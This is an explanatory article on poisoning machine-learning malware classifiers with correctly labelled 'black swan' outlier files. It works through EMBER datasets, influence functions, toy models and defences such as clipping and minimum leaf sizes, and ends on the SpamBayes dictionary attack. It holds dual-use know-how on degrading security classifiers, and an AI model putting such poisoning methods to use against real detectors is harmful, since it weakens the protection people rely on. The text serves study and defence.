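# Poisoning malware classifiers with strange but correctly labelled files, and private training data as a defence

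## How malware classifiers are trained, and what a "black swan" file is

A malware classifier is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign. Malicious files, or malware, include viruses, ransomware and spyware; benign files are everything else, such as word processors and printer drivers. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, patterns that analysts had extracted from known malware. To make a classifier with machine learning, developers instead run a training algorithm on a large collection of files, the training set, each labelled malicious or benign. The algorithm produces a model that can classify files outside the training set. Security companies install these models on their customers' computers, where they can block a program before it runs.

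Since the model depends on the examples, anyone who can add files to the training set has some influence on the verdicts. Researchers call the deliberate use of that influence poisoning. The obvious method is to label harmful files as harmless, or the reverse. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 paper by Chistyakov and Andreev for the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a method that needs no false labels. The attacker adds files so different from ordinary software that learning from them makes the model worse. Chistyakov and Andreev call such a file a "black swan".

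### From file to verdict

Suppose someone uploads a small Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that runs submitted files through about 70 antivirus products and shares the results. The program is now part of a threat feed, a stream of files and verdicts from which vendors and researchers collect training data. Vendors want these feeds because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it varies so much. It includes custom tools, many versions of one popular product, and the output of different compilers. A company can add smaller sets of files that its own staff have vetted, but these do not replace the feed.

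Next, each file needs a label. Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so the label often depends on how many antivirus products flag the file. The best-documented example is EMBER (Endgame Malware BEnchmark for Research), a public dataset of Windows files. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) labelled a file benign if no product on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did, and they acknowledged that this made the dataset fairly easy to classify. For its successor, *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected the verdicts on each file within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after it arrived. They labelled it malicious if five products with no known business or data-sharing ties to each other flagged it. They discarded files that fell between these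 thresholds.

The wait mattered for 6,315 files that Joyce and colleagues collected, which every product passed at first but enough products flagged later. Such a label records what other detectors had concluded by a certain date. A correct label matches what the file actually does, but no pipeline can check that directly.

EMBER's training algorithm works on a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the file, rather than on the program itself. Anderson and Roth's vector has 2,351 entries, which they compute from eight groups of raw features. Five groups come from parsing the Windows executable format: general facts such as file size, the header fields, the functions the program imports, the functions it exports, and its sections (the blocks of code and data). The other three don't depend on the format. They cover how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs,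 how often byte values occur at different levels of local randomness, and statistics on readable text, such as the number of strings that look like web addresses. The example record in their paper describes a console program of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions, exports none and contains 170 strings.

There is no limit to how many function names can exist, so a fixed-length vector can't give each one its own slot. EMBER instead uses the hashing trick, in which a fixed formula assigns each pair of library and function to one of 1,024 slots. This keeps the vector the same length whatever the file imports, but unrelated names can share a slot. Later versions of the extractor lengthened the full vector to 2,381 numbers in the 2018 edition and 2,568 in EMBER2024, which includes 88 new raw features that record the errors and warnings a parser raises on a malformed file.

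Anderson and Roth's dataset has 900,000 files for training (a third malicious, a third benign and a third unlabelled) and 200,000 for testing. Researchers still use the edition that followed it. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) takes one million files from that edition, 800,000 of them labelled, half as malicious and half as benign. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the same edition.

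Anderson and Roth trained their model using gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, each about one feature (such as whether the file is larger than a certain number of bytes), and each path ends in a leaf that holds a number. The algorithm adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The baseline model has 100 trees with 31 leaves each. For a new file, the model adds up the numbers from the leaves the file lands in and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

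The model gives each file a score and flags the file as malware if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are harmless programs flagged as malware, but increases false negatives, which are malicious programs the model misses. At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign test files and caught just under 93% of the malicious ones. With 100,000 test files of each kind, that is fewer than 100 false alarms and about 7,000 missed pieces of malware. Lowering the threshold to allow up to 1,000 false alarms reduces the misses to about 1,800. Vendors tend to accept more misses to keep false alarms rare. Chistyakov and Andreev list an extremely low false-positive rate among the basic requirements for such a system, and they want other layers of protection behind the classifier.

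Vendors repeat this process because malicious and benign software both change over time, which makes a trained model outdated (researchers call this concept drift). Anyone who wants to influence a model therefore gets more than one chance. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) describes an attack in this setting.

### Evasion, and the kinds of poisoning

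An attacker can also disguise the malware without touching the training data, which is called evasion. Chistyakov and Andreev give the example of Cylance, an antivirus product that outside researchers analysed in July 2019. They found the name of a popular online game in the product's whitelisting mechanism and, without changing the model, got a malicious file past it by adding strings from the game. Poisoning happens earlier and changes the model itself, so it can affect files the attacker never touches. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) make the same distinction between "causative" attacks, which influence the training data, and "exploratory" attacks, which only probe or exploit the finished model.

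Poisoning attacks differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels. This method is simple, but it may need a large share of the training set to damage the model's overall performance, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. NIST gives malware classification as an example, because attackers can submit files to a threat feed but antivirus engines label them. Severi and colleagues call clean-label poisoning a practical necessity in this field for the same reason.

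An attacker who does not control the labels may still cause wrong ones. Chistyakov and Andreev describe a case in which somebody put features typical of malware into clean files, which then reached services like VirusTotal. Once one scanner had flagged such a file by mistake, other products could copy the verdict, and similar clean files set off false alarms around the world. With black swans, every added file must have the correct label, which is a stricter condition than the attacker not controlling the labels.

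Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy until users can no longer rely on it. A targeted attack tries to change the verdict on one or a few chosen files. A backdoor attack leaves the model accurate except on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker must plant the trigger in training files and later add it to the malware that should evade detection. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use the same three categories but call availability attacks "indiscriminate".

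An older attack on spam filters resembles the black swan idea. Huang and colleagues trained a filter called SpamBayes on attack messages containing enormous word lists, in one version the whole vocabulary of a language. Anyone would correctly label these messages spam. After training, the filter gave every listed word a higher spam score, so it began to classify legitimate mail, which uses the same words, as spam. The researchers supposed that a user who kept losing real mail would switch the filter off, letting the advertisements through. Strange but correctly labelled examples can therefore poison a filter, at least one that scores words one by one.

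### The 2019 claim

Chistyakov and Andreev discuss black swans briefly and separately from wrong labels. They write that an attacker with access to a dataset can add special objects that degrade the model's performance. These objects are correctly labelled but "strange", such as "a file that's very different from those commonly used". They call the threat particularly insidious because many developers, including some "Next-Gen" vendors, train on public datasets that outsiders can easily poison. They recommend protecting the datasets and having the system "discern 'strangers'", which means recognising strange files and declining to classify them.

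The passage mentions worse performance but no target or trigger, so in NIST's terms it describes a clean-label availability attack. It also covers unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for groups and regularities among unlabelled examples, so there are no labels to be correct or incorrect. A method that groups files by similarity may well react to an outlier differently from a set of decision trees, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

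The passage describes no experiment. It gives no dataset, no poisoning rate (the share of the training set that the attacker supplied) and no measurement of a model before and after. The paper also comes from Kaspersky, which says it already has the defences the paper recommends and which competes with the "Next-Gen" vendors. The claim may still be true, but the support for it has to come from elsewhere, and most of the research on correctly labelled poison is about something rather different. Cinà and colleagues describe clean-label attacks as changes to otherwise normal examples that are too slight to notice, whereas a black swan file is conspicuous. NIST reports that one family of defences rests on the premise that poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones. If that is right, a strange file is about the easiest kind of poison to spot.

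### What makes a file strange

A black swan file has to be defined as strange relative to both the training set and the feature extractor, because the training algorithm uses only the training set, in the form that the extractor gives it. "Very different from those commonly used" is an inadequate definition because a program that runs on millions of computers may be missing from the training set, and a file that nobody has ever opened on purpose may have a thousand near-copies in it.

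*D* is the training set, and φ(*f*) is the feature vector of a file *f*. Strangeness can be measured with a score that increases as φ(*f*) gets further from the vectors in *D*. Each training file is scored in the same way against the rest of *D*. A file is strange at the 0.1% level if its score is higher than the scores of 99.9% of the training files. A black swan file is a training file that is strange in this sense and correctly labelled. The percentage is a choice, but some training files will qualify whatever it is. With EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, a 0.1% level makes about 600 of them strange even without an attack.

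The simplest strangeness score is the distance from a file's feature vector to, for instance, the nearest vector in the training set. This distance depends heavily on the features' units. EMBER turns its counts of byte values into proportions, so the straight-line distance between two files' byte histograms is at most √2, or about 1.4, even if the files have no byte value in common. File size is measured in bytes, so without rescaling, a two-byte difference in size outweighs a complete change of content, and the score mostly measures how unusual a file's size is. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) rescales the EMBER features to keep one group from dominating the models, and any measure of distance needs similar treatment.

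Another score is density, the number of training files within a fixed radius. A file with one close neighbour and no others nearby is ordinary by nearest-neighbour distance but strange by density. Both scores are weak against large batches of similar files. If an attacker submits a thousand variants of one odd file, then once they are all in the training set they are each other's neighbours, and none of them looks odd. New files should therefore be compared only with the files that were there before their batch arrived.

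Measuring how rare a combination of traits is can identify unusual files that the other two measures miss. Suppose three traits each occur in 5% of files. If they were independent, about 75 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files would have all three. If none actually do, a file with all three is a novelty, even though each trait is common and the file's feature vector may lie close to many others. Decision trees test one feature after another, so they can single out such a combination.

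The extractor can make a file's feature vector more or less unusual than the file itself. If a program calls a function that no other file in the collection uses, that function is still assigned to one of EMBER's 1,024 slots. If it shares the slot with a very common function, that part of the vector won't show that the call is unusual. A file with an odd header defect may have normal features under the 2018 extractor but unusual ones under the 2024 version, which counts parser warnings.

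### Strange, malicious and harmful

A 300-megabyte installer is larger than any file in EMBER2024, because Joyce and colleagues left out files larger than 100 megabytes. Its other features may resemble those of many smaller installers, so a density score over all the features, suitably scaled, might not pick it out. Whether it counts as strange depends on the measure, but it is benign either way. There is no reason to expect harm from adding it to the training data with the right label, since customers do download large installers and the model should be trained on them.

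Programs in a less common language are a clearer case. Pike's *doc/faq*, an answer for the website of the programming language Go, attributes frequent virus warnings about Go programs to scanners being confused by the programs' structure, "which they don't see as often as those compiled from other languages". When Paolo C. (2022) raised the problem on a mailing list, in *Golang and virustotal*, the reply from the Go side was that it happens with every new release. These are a software project's explanations of its own false alarms, and nobody measured a feature vector. Unusual structure also doesn't explain every warning. The Symantec warning described by ajstarks (2019), in *Helping to fixing Windows virus scanner false positives*, was about the "reputation" of the Go tools, not their structure. Still, if the project's explanation is even partly right, such programs are strange and benign,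 and a model trained without them makes mistakes that can be fixed by adding them to the training data with correct labels.

The first member of a new malware family (a group of malicious files with a common origin) is malicious by definition, but it need not be strange. Malware writers reuse code and packaging, so a family can be new to analysts while its vectors fall among those of older families. Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from its training data. On a measure that combines how much malware is caught with how many alarms are correct, it scored 0.90, down from 0.997 on the full test set. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the new-family test had over a hundred benign files for each malicious one, which lowers this measure. They still conclude that detection is clearly worse for new families, although the model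 recognised many of them. Nearly half of the 6,787 families in EMBER2024 have five members or fewer. A vendor that refused to train on rare malware would lose the examples it most needs.

Finally, somebody may make a file odd on purpose, so that its vector falls where the training set has few or no examples. The file may be malicious or do nothing at all, and the engines may label it correctly. Its vector doesn't necessarily distinguish it from the installer or the Go program, because the features don't include the maker's intention.

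Harm is defined separately from strangeness. Let *R*(*D*) be the error rate, on the files that customers actually meet, of the model that a given algorithm produces from *D*. A batch of files *B* is harmful to training if *R*(*D* ∪ *B*) is greater than *R*(*D*). Harm therefore depends on the algorithm and the customers' files, neither of which is part of the definition of strangeness, so a file can be harmful without being strange. Severi and colleagues tried triggers made of rare values and triggers made of common values chosen to blend in with the background, and found the attacks that blend in especially hard to defend against. Trend Micro, another vendor, warns on its page *New Research Reveals How Adversarial Attacks Can Subvert Machine Learning Systems* that malware resembling benign files can make a model trained on it prone to false positives.

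Strange files that do no harm to the classifier are the harder case for Chistyakov and Andreev's claim. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with their word lists. The scores of rare words were the easiest to change because few earlier messages supported them, but changing them achieved little because rare words seldom appear in later mail. Likewise, a strange file has the most influence on the classifier because few training examples resemble it, but a customer's next file is also least likely to resemble it.

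## How one correctly labelled outlier can change a model

A strange file harms customers only if training on it changes the model's verdicts on ordinary files. Chistyakov and Andreev assert that this can happen but give no mechanism. A mechanism does exist, but its strength depends heavily on the training algorithm and on how developers preprocess the feature vectors.

### The pull of a single file

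Many training algorithms work by minimising an average. The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. A loss function *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model with these parameters does on a training example *z*, which is a feature vector *x* with its label *y*. With *n* examples, the algorithm looks for the parameters that minimise

(1/*n*) [*L*(*z*₁, θ) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, θ)].

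Call the result θ̂. At θ̂ the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction, so the pulls of the training files cancel out. A new file *z* upsets this balance. Its pull is its gradient, ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), which lists how fast its own loss changes with each parameter. How far the parameters then move depends on how sharply the average loss of the other files curves upwards around θ̂. The Hessian *H*, a matrix of second derivatives, records that curvature. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, take a classic result from statistics that combines the two:

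change in θ̂ ≈ −(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

We can derive it by setting the gradient of the new total to zero, replacing that gradient near θ̂ with its straight-line approximation, and solving for the change, dropping terms much smaller than 1/*n*. The same reasoning shows that the loss on any other file *z*′ changes by about −(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*′, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

Koh and Liang work out a training file's influence for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A training file has a large gradient if the model gives its correct label a low probability. The inverse Hessian amplifies this gradient if it points in a direction in which the other files vary little. A black swan file's gradient points in such a direction almost by definition, but under the logistic loss it is large only if the existing model gets the file wrong.

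The formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which may not hold for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) lists this assumption as a limitation. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched the results of leaving an image out and retraining. However, those images were all fairly ordinary, and the formula can fail badly for an unusual file.

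### Six files and one outlier

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature. Three benign files have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the label −1, and three malicious files have the values 5, 6 and 7 and the label +1. A linear model gives each file the score *wx* + *b* and flags it if the score is positive. Least squares sets the slope *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels. Here the slope is 3/7, about 0.43, and the score crosses zero at 4, halfway between the groups.

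The training set now gains a malicious file with the value 100, correctly labelled +1. The old line gives it a score of about 41, which classifies it correctly, but squared loss counts this as an error of 40 because the label is 1. Refitting flattens the line to a slope of about 0.012, which lowers the score at 100 to 1.12 and moves the boundary to about 5.7. The model now misses the malicious file at 5.

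The influence formula correctly predicts that the slope falls, but it puts the fall at about 138 when the actual fall is 0.417. The formula treats the curvature as fixed, whereas a file this far out adds a great deal of curvature. For least squares, dividing the prediction by 1 + *h* corrects it exactly, where *h* = *x*ᵀ(*nH*)⁻¹*x* is the file's leverage (with a 1 appended to *x* for the constant). The leverage here is about 329, so the corrected fall is 138 divided by 330, or about 0.42, which matches the actual fall.

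Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, study the same error in predictions of what removing files would do. In this case the uncorrected formula underestimates the effect, so they multiply each file's share by 1/(1 − *h*), with *h* measured while the file is still in the training set. They tested this with logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The corrected predictions closely matched the results of retraining, while the uncorrected ones were typically too low. The gap narrowed when examples far outnumbered features. In the seven-file fit above, the uncorrected formula would underestimate the effect of removing the odd file by a factor of 330, so a developer using it to look for suspiciously influential files could miss the most influential one.

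Squared loss is an unusual choice for a classifier because it penalises correct scores that are too far from zero. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y*(*wx* + *b*)), is zero for any file on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size. Many lines achieve zero hinge loss on the six original files. Support vector machines (SVMs), which are trained with this loss, use the flattest of these lines, which has a slope of 1 and a boundary at 4. This line gives the malicious file at 100 a score of 96, so the file's loss and gradient are both zero and the boundary stays at 4, as it would if the file were at a million. Logistic loss never reaches zero, but it is so close to zero for a confident correct score that the result is practically the same.

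Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, finds something similar with thousands of features. With logistic loss, the analysis suggests that training examples farther from the boundary have less influence on average. But Cui assumes Gaussian data, and Gaussian points in thousands of dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, so none of them is a black swan. Cui's labels also follow a single straight boundary. The finding therefore fits the malicious file at 100 but does not show what happens when a distant file is on the wrong side.

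The model changes if the file at 100 is benign, again with the correct label. The old hinge-loss line gives it a score of +96 and a loss of 97. Moving the boundary past 100 would mean missing all the malware, and keeping it at 4 gives a large loss unless the line is nearly flat. With the boundary at 4, a small increase in slope lowers the loss on the six ordinary files by 12 per unit of slope, but raises the loss on the odd one by 96 per unit. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the best fit has a slope of exactly 0 and a constant of −1, so it classifies every file as benign. The four benign files have no loss and the three malicious ones have a loss of 2 each, for a total of 6.

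Least squares does no better with the benign outlier. Its slope turns slightly negative and its boundary moves to 1.6, so it flags the benign file at 1 and misses all three malicious files. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that logistic regression flattens in a similar way, with severe outliers driving its estimated coefficients to zero and never to infinity. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, includes extreme feature values as well as wrong labels among the things that can mislead logistic regression. A linear model has to follow one trend along the whole axis, and a benign file at 100 contradicts the trend in the other six files even though its label is true.

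### More files, more features and regularisation

This example has only seven training files, and enough extra ordinary files would outweigh the odd one. With eight copies of each of the six ordinary files, the benign file at 100 still flattens the hinge-loss line to slope 0. With nine copies, the boundary returns to 4 and the model misclassifies the odd file. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the odd file's distance. With 100,000 copies of each file, about the size of EMBER's 600,000 labelled files, a single benign file would have to lie beyond 1.2 million to have the same effect. A raw count or a file size in bytes can reach that value, but a feature with a fixed range, such as a proportion of bytes, cannot.

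Additional features also help, because the odd file will usually be odd in more than one. Suppose the benign file at 100 also has the value 100 in a second feature, where the six ordinary files all have 0. A weight of 1 on the first feature, −0.97 on the second and the old constant of −4 give the odd file a score of −1, which correctly classifies it as benign. The ordinary files' scores don't change. EMBER's original vectors have 2,351 entries, so a model has many ways to fit one strange file like this. An attacker would have to find a file that is extreme in a feature the model relies on and unremarkable in all the others.

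Regularisation usually adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the influence formula, this adds λ to the curvature in every direction, including those in which the training files barely vary. *H*⁻¹ can then multiply a gradient's length by at most 1/λ, so to first order one file can move the parameters by at most ‖∇*L*‖/(λ*n*). Rubinstein and Hopkins saw the same damping in their experiments, where the corrected and uncorrected predictions agreed once λ was large. But the penalty does not correct the seven-file hinge-loss fit, because the outlier drives the slope to 0, where the penalty is smallest.

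### Scaling the features

Developers often rescale features before training a linear model or a neural network, and an outlier can do damage at that stage even if it would have added nothing to the loss. Min-max scaling maps a feature's smallest training value to 0 and its largest to 1. If the values run from 0 to 10, then 2 becomes 0.2 and 8 becomes 0.8. If a file with a value of 1,000 is added to the training set, 2 becomes 0.002 and 8 becomes 0.008. The difference between two ordinary files with those values shrinks from 0.6 to 0.006, regardless of the outlier's label.

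A linear model without regularisation can exactly offset the feature's hundredfold shrinkage by using a weight 100 times as large. With L2 regularisation, the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large, so the fitted model uses the feature less. In methods that compare files by distance, the feature has almost no effect compared with features that still spread over the full range. Neural networks learn more slowly from it because the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to its input.

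Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, prevents most of this. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot use an initial training set to scale the features of BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs, to between 0 and 1, and clip modified values that fall outside that range. If a developer instead refits the scaler every time the model is retrained, a file with a value of 1,000 sets the new maximum and is scaled to 1, so clipping at 1 doesn't change it. The limits have to come from older data or from percentiles that one file can't move.

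In the six-file example, suppose the developer had fixed a limit of 10 before the odd file arrived, so that its value of 100 becomes 10:

| Odd file added | Least squares, no limit | Least squares, limit of 10 | Hinge loss, no limit | Hinge loss, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, at 100 | boundary 5.7; misses the malware at 5 | boundary 4.4; no errors on the six | boundary 4; no errors | boundary 4; no errors |
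| Benign, at 100 | trend reversed; flags the benign file at 1 and misses all three malicious files | boundary 6.1; misses the malware at 5 and 6 | flat line; misses all three malicious files | boundary 4.5; no errors on the six |

Clipping fixes the least-squares model when the odd file is malicious, and the hinge-loss model when the odd file is benign. Least squares with a benign odd file still misses two malicious files, because even when clipped to 10 the odd file is well on the wrong side of the boundary, and there are only six other files to offset its effect.

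Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. If eleven files have the whole-number values from 0 to 10, the median and the interquartile range are both 5, so 2 and 8 become −0.6 and 0.6. Adding a file with the value 1,000 raises both to 5.5, and 2 and 8 become about −0.64 and 0.45. The ordinary files stay well separated, but the odd file is scaled to about 181, so a learner that is sensitive to distance still needs clipping. Robust scaling also fails for a feature that is 0 in more than three quarters of the files, because its interquartile range is 0. Hashed slots for rarely imported functions may well be such features.

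Another remedy is to compress large values. Ayeni (2018), in *Linear classifier, least-squares cost function, and outliers*, shows numerically how outliers shift a least-squares boundary and how a simple scaling reduces this effect. With the malicious file at 100, taking the logarithm of every value before the least-squares fit puts the boundary at about 4.04 in the original units, and the model again classifies all seven files correctly.

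### Decision trees

Decision trees, the basis of EMBER's baseline model, need none of these precautions because their threshold questions use only the order of the values. The best first split of the six files is between 3 and 5, and an algorithm that puts thresholds at midpoints chooses 4. Adding a malicious file at 100 does not change this threshold, because the file falls on the malicious side. Moving that file to a million does not change it either, because it is still the largest value.

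A benign file at 100 also falls on the malicious side. The algorithm can then add a second split at 53.5, halfway between 7 and 100, and give the odd file its own leaf. The model now classifies all seven training files correctly. The harm is confined to values above 53.5, where the model will classify every file as benign because of one example. Customers with ordinary files won't notice, but a malicious file above 53.5 would get through.

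Developers can prevent even this by setting a minimum number of training files per leaf. With a minimum of 20, a single odd file must share a leaf with at least 19 others, and the leaf predicts the majority label. An attacker who submits 20 similar files can satisfy the minimum, so the limit only defends against lone outliers.

In boosting, a file that the earlier trees get wrong continues to influence the later ones. With the usual logistic loss, though, one file's influence on the model's score is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is never more than 1 in size, however extreme the file's features are. Strange files can also use up the model's capacity. Anderson and Roth's baseline model has 31 leaves per tree, and a leaf that isolates a strange cluster can't also be used to tell ordinary files apart. With 100 trees, an attacker would need many strange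 clusters, or a large one, to use up a noticeable share of the leaves.

Boosted trees can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Dolejš and colleagues attacked a boosted-tree detector, built with the LightGBM library, using subtle changes to files rather than outliers. Even if a tree ignores how far away a file lies, it can still change when many files are placed close to a threshold.

### Neural networks

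A neural network can also follow more than one trend. Suppose it starts with the hinge-loss line, *x* − 4, and subtracts 1.043 × max(0, *x* − 7), which a single unit of a common type of network can compute. This term is zero for every value up to 7, so the six ordinary files keep their scores. At 100, the score drops from 96 to −1, the score a benign file there needs. The network has fitted the outlier separately, but as with the tree, the drawback is in the empty region, where any file above about 77 now counts as benign.

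Whether training finds such a solution depends on the network and the data. Yang and colleagues observed something like it in a drift-detection network that compresses and reconstructs malware feature vectors. As they added more poisoned benign files carrying a trigger, the network learned to place files with that trigger further from the centre of the benign group, and their attack became less successful.

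In a neural network, a training example's distance from a test example is a poor guide to its influence. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dog and fish photographs. The first was an SVM with a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel, and training images far from a test image had almost no influence on its classification. The second was Inception, a large image network, with only the last layer retrained. Influence in this network depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were dogs that looked nothing like the fish. A strange file can therefore affect how a network classifies very different files if the network's learned features connect them.

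Koh and Liang also used this connection for an attack. They altered one of the 1,800 training images so slightly that the stored picture looked the same, kept its label, and retrained the last layer. They attacked each of the 591 correctly classified test images separately and flipped the network's prediction for 335 of them. Measured in pixels, the change to the training image was less than 1% of an image's average distance from the centre of its class, but measured in the last layer's features, it was about as large as that average distance. Koh and Liang explain that the attack pushes the image in a direction where the training data vary little, which is the same weakness that the inverse Hessian describes. They expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows. An example may therefore be an outlier to the final layer of a network but look ordinary in every measure taken on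 the input.

An outlier can also disrupt training through batch normalisation, which many neural networks use. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of 99 files with values spread evenly between 0 and 10, two files at 2 and 8 are about 2 standard deviations apart. Adding a file at 1,000 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 99, which leaves the two files 0.06 standard deviations apart, so the network can hardly distinguish the ordinary files in that training step. The outlier also shifts the running averages that the network stores for later predictions, but usually only a little, because it affects one batch among thousands.

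An odd file can also produce a gradient so large that it dominates the training step. Gradient clipping limits the length of the batch's combined gradient, but it shrinks every file's contribution by the same factor, so the step still points mainly in the odd file's direction. Clipping each file's gradient before adding them up avoids this but takes more computation.

### Research on adding out-of-distribution data

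An attacker who can add one file to a training set can probably add more. Researchers have measured the effect of unusual data that make up a sizeable part of a training set, though mostly with images and without an attacker. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that a small amount of such data can improve a classifier, but more of the same data can make it worse.

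Their simplest case has one feature, like the example above. The ordinary examples come from two classes with means at −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10, so the classes overlap heavily. The out-of-distribution examples come from the same two classes shifted by a distance Δ, and are labelled correctly. The classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages. With *n* ordinary and *m* shifted examples, the threshold is off by *m*Δ/(*n* + *m*) on average, and this bias grows with *m*. But adding examples also reduces the threshold's variance. With 100 ordinary examples and a shift of 1.6, the error on ordinary data was lowest with 28 shifted examples. Beyond that, the added bias outweighed the reduction in variance.

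A shift of 1.6 is tiny compared with a standard deviation of 10, and such examples would not be called black swans. A single example displaced by 100 moves the threshold by about 1 and hardly changes the variance, so it does harm from the start. The midpoint rule is also very sensitive in small datasets. Applied to the six files with the malicious file at 100, it puts the threshold at 15.75 and misses all three of the other malicious files.

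De Silva and colleagues then trained neural networks on photographs of birds and cats and added rotated versions. As the number of slightly rotated images grew, the error fell steadily. With larger angles, it fell at first and then rose. This rise after an initial fall also occurred with blurred images and with sketches added to photographs of animals. But when they added ImageNet images to CIFAR-10, another standard collection with the same kinds of objects, the error kept falling, though more slowly than it would have with additional CIFAR-10 images. Data augmentation, pre-training and tuning the training settings did not prevent the deterioration in a test that added ships and trucks to a bird-and-cat task. That test is weaker evidence about black swan files, since ships and trucks have no correct label in a choice between birds and cats.

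The proportions in these experiments also differ greatly from those in a malware feed. For the rotated birds and cats, De Silva and colleagues report clear harm when there were 20 out-of-distribution images for each ordinary one. Several of their datasets had only 10 or 25 ordinary images per class. As the number of ordinary examples increased, the initial benefit of adding out-of-distribution examples faded, and with enough ordinary examples, every such addition raised the error. A vendor with hundreds of thousands of ordinary files should expect little benefit from unrelated odd files, and little harm unless they make up an appreciable share of the training set. However, De Silva and colleagues drew their additions at random from a fixed source, whereas an attacker could select the most damaging files.

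Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* that a larger mixture of training data doesn't always reduce errors on out-of-distribution test data. They define out-of-distribution data as data outside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example. Under this definition, a black swan file can distort what counts as out-of-distribution, as well as distorting the classifier. For the six files, the hull runs from 1 to 7. Adding one file at 100 extends the hull to 100, so a file at 50 counts as in-distribution even though the nearest training file is 43 units away.

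### When an outlier does harm

To first order, the influence of one training file on another file's loss is a product of the training file's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the other file's gradient, divided by *n*, the number of training files. To affect customers' files, the outlier therefore needs a substantial gradient, which it has if the model misclassifies it or if the loss penalises scores that overshoot the correct label. It must also shift the parameters in a direction that few other training files counteract and that changes the model's scores for customers' files.

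Meeting either of the last two requirements makes the other harder to meet, as it did for the rare words in the SpamBayes attack. An outlier can meet both only where the training set poorly represents some group of customers' files.

Koh and Liang set up such a case with hospital records. They trained logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would be readmitted. Only 24 of the patients were children, and 3 of them had been readmitted. They then removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had been. Every remaining label was correct, but the model now misjudged many of the children in the test data. For one such child, the 4 children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

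Koh and Liang skewed the sample by removing records, but adding records could skew it too. If a vendor has hardly any programs written in Go and someone submits a batch of Go malware, the model may learn to flag Go programs in general, even if every file in the batch is correctly labelled. The vendor's thousands of ordinary files in other languages would do little to prevent this.

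## What experiments with correctly labelled poison show

A preliminary literature search found no experiment that added black swan files to a malware classifier's training set and then measured its errors on ordinary files, though one may exist. The evidence comes from related experiments, in which researchers gave correctly labelled poison to spam filters, malware classifiers and tools that group malware into families. Some of the poison was very strange, and some blended in with ordinary examples. Most of the researchers who attacked malware classifiers were trying to plant a backdoor, not to lower general accuracy.

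### Word lists in a spam filter

The word-list attack, also called the dictionary attack, did general damage to the spam filter SpamBayes. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, mostly words. For each token, it estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam from how often the token has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2008 paper, describe a test with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. An attacker who controls 1% of such a training set controls about 100 messages.

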